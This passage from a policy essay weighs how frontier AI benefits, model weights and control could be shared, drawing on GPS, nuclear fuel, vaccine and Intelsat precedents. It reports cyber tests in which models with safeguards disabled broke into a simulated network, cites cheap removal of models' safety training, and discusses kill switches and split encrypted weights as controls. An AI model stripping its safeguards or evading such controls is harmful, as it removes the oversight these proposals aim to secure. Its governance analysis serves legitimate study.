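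China's reason for building its own system was more obviously military. It approved BeiDou in 1994. In 1996, during a crisis over Taiwan, its army reportedly lost track of two test missiles and suspected that the United States had interfered with GPS. China joined Galileo as a partner in 2003, but the Europeans kept it out of the sensitive work. China completed its worldwide system in 2020. Russia already had one, GLONASS, which dates from the Cold War.

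These rival systems duplicate a free product, but they also give every user a backup. When Galileo failed for about six days in July 2019, most users noticed nothing because their receivers could also use the other systems.

### Patterns across the cases

The cases differ most in how much it costs the supplier to serve one more country, which partly explains how reliable the supply was.

| Product | Cost of serving one more country | Can the supplier exclude one country? | Who built or kept their own technology |
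|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful explosions | A nuclear device and a team to fire it | Yes | India |
| Reactor fuel | Part of a small reserve, though the buyer pays for it | Yes, through the eligibility rules | Brazil and Iran |
| Seabed revenue | A smaller share for the others | Not easily, but a miner can leave the system | Mainly countries that were already industrial powers |
| Vaccine doses | During a shortage, doses that people at home go without | Yes | India under licence; the South African hub in part |
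| GPS signal | Nothing | Only by jamming a region | Europe and China |

New users of the GPS signal take nothing from existing ones, so the United States had little reason to ration it. Vaccine doses were scarce when they were most valuable, and COVAX got them late. An AI service falls somewhere between the two, because the model isn't used up but each answer uses computing power. If computing power became scarce, a developer would have to choose between paying customers and recipients of free access, as vaccine makers had to choose among their buyers. A promise of a fixed share of capacity, like the 20% in the Pandemic Agreement, would protect recipients better than a promise of whatever is left over.

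Generous offers also did not stop countries from building their own technology when they had both the means and a strong reason to want independence. GPS was free, but Europe and China still spent billions on their own satellites. Countries without the money kept using GPS, and the United Arab Emirates chose to rely on imported nuclear fuel although it could probably have afforded a small enrichment plant. Better terms seem to matter most to countries that are undecided or cannot afford an alternative.

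In three of the fields, negotiators also replaced a duty to share technology with something weaker. The nuclear powers agreed only to "facilitate" sharing, mining companies no longer had to sell their equipment, and vaccine makers share their know-how only if they agree to. In each case, the owners of the technology could refuse to take part, and a treaty without them would have achieved little. Recipients had the most leverage where they held something the owners needed. The nuclear powers wanted signatures on the NPT, for instance, and vaccine makers want pathogen samples. Countries that host data centres or supply chips may have similar leverage over AI developers. But leverage when a treaty is signed does not guarantee payment later. Companies may pay little if they can use the shared resource anyway, as the Cali Fund shows.

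### Three differences in AI

AI software is much easier to copy than any of these technologies. Someone who stole the plans for an enrichment plant would still need years to build it, whereas someone who stole a model's weights could start using them as soon as they had enough computers. Withholding the technology therefore depends more on security, and a mistake is harder to reverse. Because the software is easy to copy, sharing the product may also need less organisation than COVAX did. Dennis and colleagues found that ChatGPT was available in all but seven UN member countries in January 2025, without any treaty. But China, Russia and Iran were among the seven, so a market can reach most of the world and still leave out the developer's rivals.

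The second difference is that an AI service may help its users build the technology themselves. Reactor fuel doesn't help a country design centrifuges, and a GPS signal doesn't help it build satellites, but a strong model can write the code for training another model and produce some of the data. This makes advanced AI more like the peaceful nuclear explosion, where the useful product and the dangerous technology were almost the same thing. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* considers a "Frontier AI Collaborative", partly inspired by Gavi and the fuel bank, that would give underserved countries access to advanced models. It warns that the systems best able to defend against dangerous AI may themselves be exceptionally easy to misuse. Sharing could also speed up a race. Dennis and colleagues cite research suggesting that a country too far behind to compete might start trying once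 shared technology narrowed the gap.

One possible bargain would give countries access to AI if they joined an agreement on safety, as in the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s. The nuclear fuel bank's history suggests that this bargain should not require countries to give up the right to build their own models, because that demand would probably cause the same fight as the early fuel proposals. A condition on conduct, such as letting inspectors test dangerous models, would improve safety somewhat without limiting that right.

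Finally, the owner of an AI system may be a company. The American government owned the GPS satellites, so it could promise their signal itself. An AI developer can promise access that its government then forbids, as happened with Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026, or a government can promise access that a developer does not want to give. Vaccines raised the same difficulty, since the WHO could set up a hub but could not make Moderna teach there. An international promise of AI services therefore needs the developer to commit to supplying the service and its government to commit to not blocking it.

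The fuel bank avoids part of this problem by storing the product outside the supplier's control. An AI version could keep a copy of a strong model, and the computers to run it, in a country that recipients trust. But the developer would have to accept the security risk. The reserve would also need constant renewal because, unlike uranium in a sealed cylinder, which stays usable for decades, a stored model could fall well behind the frontier within a year.

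## Choosing between shared benefits, shared models and shared control

Whether a developer should let a copy of its best model leave its own computers depends on how much harm the copy could do in the wrong hands and how much others should trust the developer to hold the model alone.

### The case for keeping the model closed

The best recent evidence of the danger comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with good defences and no deliberate weaknesses. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

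No staff were defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results do not show how the models perform in public use. But the test without safeguards is the relevant one for deciding whether to share a model's weights, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. Some open-weight models need little or no such modification. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, refused none of the hacking or hazardous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On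 safety, it didn’t*.

Keeping the best models closed also gives defenders a head start, which they would not have if developers published the weights at launch. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model that hacks about as well as GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability, so the wait could be longer.

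More copies also mean more chances of theft. Suppose a developer shares its model's weights with 19 governments, and each of the 20 holders has an independent 2% chance of having its copy stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one copy is stolen that year is then 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, compared with 2% if the developer had kept the weights to itself.

Sharing a model can also make a race more dangerous. In the 2016 race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 gave a 60% chance of disaster. If the runner-up gets the leader's weights and closes half the gap, the lead falls to 0.1, the leader cuts its safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

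Finally, publication is permanent, so if nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, waiting keeps both choices available.

All of this assumes that a copy would make attackers much more dangerous than they already are. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open-weight models are now so close to the frontier that restricting closed models no longer achieves much. But even a few months' delay is valuable if defenders use it to repair their software. The assumption that is harder to defend is that the owner, and the government with authority over it, will use the model well, or that somebody could stop them if they didn't.

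### The case for sharing the model

When the United States cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026, a hospital running an open model on its own computers could keep using it. AISI worries about misuse of open weights but counts this among their benefits. The user's data stays on the premises, and no provider can change or retire the model.

For many countries, the alternative to open models is renting access to AI hosted abroad. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the chips that AI needs. Countries without these chips can still download smaller models that run on ordinary servers. Gomes also expects restrictions to push people towards unapproved tools, foreign providers and smuggled chips, where nobody can monitor them. American authorities broke up one network that had smuggled at least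 $160 million of Nvidia chips in about eight months.

Governments could also restrict access to open models. In July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which led to organised protests from the industry. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) therefore advises countries to keep their own copies of the weights and the computers to run them, rather than count on downloading the weights later.

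Sharing the model also brings competition. Any company with enough computers can sell the same open model, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. In AISI's tests, a long hacking exercise cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model that didn't get as far.

The most important argument for sharing models is that if a company or government tried to use the best AI to seize power, outsiders with the same model would have a better chance of detecting the plan and defending themselves. They could also examine the model before anything went wrong. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that researchers with the weights can check a developer's claims against how its model behaves, and that some safety research is impossible without the weights.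 Z.AI, which helped write the framework, gains commercially from openness, but AISI does not, and it agrees that some safety research requires the weights.

Sharing could even make a race less intense, because a company that expects to receive the winner's model has less to lose by coming second. Suppose this halves enmity in the race model, from 0.5 to 0.25. Even with its lead cut to 0.1, the leader could maintain a safety level of 0.1 ÷ 0.25 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster would be back at 60%. So the effect depends on whether sharing reduces enmity by as large a proportion as it reduces the lead, and no one has measured that for AI companies.

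Supporters of open weights respond to concerns about misuse by arguing that closed models can be misused too. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers broke the safety training of an OpenAI model with ten examples and less than $0.20, using the company's own service for adapting models. But OpenAI can close the account and fix the service, while nobody can fix a copy of an open model on an attacker's computer, which weakens this reply. A better reply is that the largest open models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and modify. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the danger from frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers.

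The case for sharing a model depends on defenders gaining at least as much from it as attackers do, or on the owner being more dangerous than anyone likely to download it. Either is plausible if the model is slightly better than the open ones people already have. But if it can break into a well-defended network for $168, the case for sharing it requires a great deal of distrust in the owner.

### When neither is good enough

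The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a test based on marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. In 2024 a US government agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it wanted the government to be ready to act as models improved. A drafter should repeat the test for each new model, because the result can change within months. *Beyond the Binary* proposes graded releases that work in a similar way.

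Combining marginal risk with trust in the owner gives four situations.

| | People can trust the owner, or stop it | People cannot trust the owner or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **A copy adds little danger** | Share whatever is cheapest and most useful | Share the model |
| **A copy adds serious danger** | Keep the model closed and share what it yields | Keep the model closed and divide the decisions about it |

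The bottom right situation is the difficult one, and it probably describes the strongest models of late 2026. Publishing these models would give attackers powerful tools, but leaving them with their owners means relying on a few executives and the governments with authority over them. The remaining option is to keep one system where it is and require several parties to agree on how to use it.

### What outside evaluators can decide

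Outside evaluation is the mildest form of shared control. AISI tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. OpenAI launched the model later that month with a rating of "Critical", its own highest for hacking danger. On December 1, AISI published its results, which it said supported the rating. AISI could choose its tests and publish what it found, but OpenAI decided whether to launch the model, what safeguards to use and who would get access.

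Evaluators who work inside a company can see more than a government team that has four days with one model. With enough access, they can study unreleased models and check how staff use them, which would help with the danger of a company gaining a lead that nobody outside knows about. But unless their contract says otherwise, they cannot block a release, take a model away from an executive who misuses it, or decide what the company trains next. The company that gave them access can usually also withdraw it.

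Evaluators' reports still matter if someone else has the power to act on them, such as the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, a regulator or a court. A sharing plan that relies on evaluators should therefore guarantee them access to internal models for a fixed number of years, let them publish without the company's approval except for narrow redactions for security, and name the body that must respond to their warnings.

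### How Intelsat divided its votes

Some researchers would go much further and put the leading AI project under the joint control of several governments. They would base it on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite system. In the early 1960s, the United States had the technology and the money to build the system alone, but it brought in allies. It did so partly to score a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and partly because the telephone company AT&T might otherwise have built a private monopoly that served only rich countries.

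Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat was owned and run. Under a temporary agreement in 1964, the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia became its joint owners. They put in capital and paid for the service, and in return they got a share of the earnings and free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. COMSAT, a private company created under an American law, ran the system.

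Each country's votes depended on how much it was likely to use the satellites. The United States began with just over 60%, and the rules for admitting new members kept it above 50.5%. It could therefore block anything, but it could not do everything it wanted:

- Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree.
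- For some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Europe could delay them but not block them for ever.

In practice, Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973, by which time the satellites covered the world. It capped the American vote at 40% and began to move management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself. Intelsat's members shared income, technical knowledge and decisions, which makes it a much more generous precedent than a profit-sharing pledge.

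### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts these rules to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The proposal is tentative, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong.

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more existing companies to build the AI and forbid frontier training outside the project. The United States would own 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would be for countries that follow the rules, including those that do not join, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other members.

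A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or its weights or setting the values the AI follows, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the United States and all eight other founders could together reach 67% without anyone else's support.

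However, companies can buy shares but get no votes, so the United States could end up with a two-thirds majority by itself. If companies bought the whole 23% on sale and the project counted only the other 77%, the American share would be 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5%. The only check left would be the requirement that the founders agree separately, and the draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves that requirement out. Anyone copying this design should check the voting percentages with the nonvoting shares removed.

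The proposal backs up votes with physical and technical controls. Half of the computing would be outside the United States, and every founding government would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock the model. These measures matter because a country that had just built superintelligence could ignore a vote. It would find it harder to run a model it could not decrypt, although it might copy the weights while they were unlocked.

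One serious objection is that the project would deliberately create a monopoly, so if its internal checks failed, there would be no outside rival to resist it. Forethought lists concentration of power among its main doubts and accepts that nine founders are unjustly unrepresentative of the world. In a forum discussion of the earlier report, *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, a reader doubted that a project with so many partners could stop the technology from spreading. Involving nine governments would give thieves more targets, though splitting the weights would make each target less useful.

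In 1964 the United States agreed to accept weaker terms later because it expected its lead to shrink anyway. A lead in AI might grow instead, and Forethought notes that the United States would then be less willing to make the same trade. But its allies have more to bargain with than they did in the 1960s, because American developers depend on chips from Taiwan and chip-making machines from the Netherlands.

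### Offering benefits so that others hold back

The allies that joined Intelsat got votes as well as a service. A country can concede less by offering other states only the benefits. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a 2024 forum post, treats such offers as a trade that serves both giver and recipient. It compares them to the Marshall Plan, under which the United States helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War and gained allies and markets.

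The United States could use shared benefits to reward states that join a coalition on safe AI. It could also offer rivals enough benefits to stop them from racing, which would protect the American lead and give American developers time for safety work. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggested in 2023 that access could attract states to common rules, and Dennis and colleagues also list this among the reasons for sharing benefits.

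A giver can finely adjust what it offers. It can share a narrow medical model instead of a general one, share models one to three generations behind its best system, limit their speed or the number of copies, and keep the right to cut off access.

The post distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged, from power sharing, which changes it. Sharing model weights, offensive weapons or a veto over releases counts as power sharing. The distinction is not sharp, since a very large payment that the giver cannot take back may also shift the balance. An agreement should match what the giver gives up to what it asks for. A country might promise to inspect its local laboratories in return for some cheap API access, but one asked to close its own frontier programme will probably want some power.

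Payments for restraint can also backfire, because a country with no AI programme might start one in order to be paid to stop it.

Wiaterek and Snoeij object that if the United States designs the offer to keep its lead, benefit sharing becomes a tool of influence, like foreign aid, and calling it "sharing" can disguise the recipients' dependence. The countries that most need AI would have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers and would gain little AI capability of their own. Wiaterek and Snoeij want these countries to bargain together and suggest India as a possible leader. India is OpenAI's second-largest market, so it could ask for the means to develop advanced AI locally as well as access to existing models.

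This objection is strong against offers meant to protect an American lead, because those offers are partly intended to keep the recipient weaker. It is weaker against a safety agreement that binds both sides. One simple test of an offer is whether the giver accepts the inspections and limits it asks of the recipient.

### What a rival would need before taking payment

A payment is mostly a gain for a country that could never build frontier AI. But if a country that could build it, such as China, accepted a payment instead, it would give up its protection against whoever builds it first. A larger payment would not solve this problem, because a sufficiently dominant leader could stop paying or take the money back.

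The rival's position depends on three lengths of time. An agreement is safe for it only if

time to notice a breach + time to restart its own programme < time the leader needs for a decisive lead.

Suppose inspectors would notice a secret American training run within one month and China would then need five months to restart. The agreement protects China only if the United States could not gain a decisive lead in those six months. At today's pace of research, that may be a reasonable bet. If AI made research ten times faster, six months would bring five years' worth of progress, and China would be foolish to accept the agreement.

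Before taking payment in place of capability, a rival would therefore probably want:

- limits on the leader's own development, with inspectors it trusts
- permission to keep its chips and engineers, so that it can restart
- a large deposit with a neutral party, which it receives if the leader breaks the agreement
- a way to stop the leader from using AI against it, such as a veto or a switch like those in the Intelsat proposal

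Only the deposit is a financial benefit. The other three give the rival either information, a fallback or a share of control, so payment alone is unlikely to persuade the rival. *Sharing the AI Windfall* supports phased agreements and deposits of this kind, but it leaves open how any promise could hold once one side can break it without consequences.

### Seven questions for a sharing plan

Anyone drafting or criticizing a plan can ask the same seven questions about it. Suppose a developer that earns $500 billion a year offers 10% of its profits to a public fund and a free AI service to a billion people, but keeps the model weights and all the votes.

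1. **Which concern is the plan supposed to answer?** The developer has to name it. This plan is aimed at unequal income and at people who cannot afford AI, and nothing in it is aimed at power.
2. **How much will people receive, and when?** The fund gets $50 billion a year, which is about $6 for everyone alive or $1,000 each for 50 million people who have lost their jobs. It gets nothing in a year when the developer spends all its profits on computing. The free service may add little if many of the billion already use a free version.
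3. **Who can cancel it, and at what cost?** The board can. With next year's dollar worth 95 cents today, ending the payments for good would save the company $50 billion ÷ 0.05, or $1 trillion. The plan includes no binding device that would make it lose as much.
4. **What could recipients still do a month after supply stopped?** They could reread old answers and look for another supplier.
5. **Who outside the company can use its strongest model?** Nobody, unless the free service includes it. A billion people could have accounts while the company kept a much better model for itself.
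6. **Which decisions can outsiders block?** None.
7. **How much danger would a copy of the model add?** If the model hacks as well as GPT-6.2 Astra and no open model comes close, the danger is serious, and the developer has a good reason to keep the weights. It does not follow that it should keep all the votes.

The table scores the plan from 0 (no help) to 2 (largely solves the problem).

| Concern | Score | Reason |
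|---|---|---|
| Unequal income | 1 | $50 billion helps, but it is small and easy to cancel |
| High prices and too little supply | 1 | A billion people pay nothing; the price for everyone else stays the same |
| Slower innovation by others | 0 | Free personal accounts do not give start-ups fair terms |
| Dependence on one supplier | 0 | Reliance on the company may increase |
| Political or military power | 0 | The company alone still directs its strongest model |

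The developer could improve any of these scores, but most of the obvious changes would leave its exclusive control intact.

| Single change | What happens to exclusive control |
|---|---|
| Pay 50% of profits instead of 10% | It stays, though the company has $200 billion less a year to spend on computing |
| Give the fund shares with 10% of the votes | It stays, because the other shareholders can outvote the fund |
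| Let outside evaluators in | It stays, but outsiders know more about how the company uses it |
| Publish the weights of today's best model | It ends for that model and returns when the company builds a better one |
| Give an independent body a veto over every leading model, including internal ones | It ends for as long as the veto works |

The veto would reduce exclusive control the most without giving attackers a copy of the model. It should cover who may use the strongest models inside the company, what they may use them for, when the company may release them, and whether it may train a stronger one. The company should not choose the members of the body that holds the veto, and those members need evaluators who can tell them what is happening. They also need a technical means of enforcement, such as holding one of the keys required to run the model, because a company powerful enough to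 be a concern could ignore a written objection. The veto raises the plan's score on power from 0 to 1, but not to 2, since the body could misuse its position or give in to pressure, and the veto does nothing for the start-ups or for a hospital that depends on the service.

The answer to the seventh question could change this choice. If open models were already nearly as capable as the developer's, a duty to publish the weights of every new model would add little danger and end exclusive control more thoroughly than a veto. The developer could accept that duty by contract, or a government could require something close to it through compulsory licensing, which forces an owner to let others use its technology for a fee.
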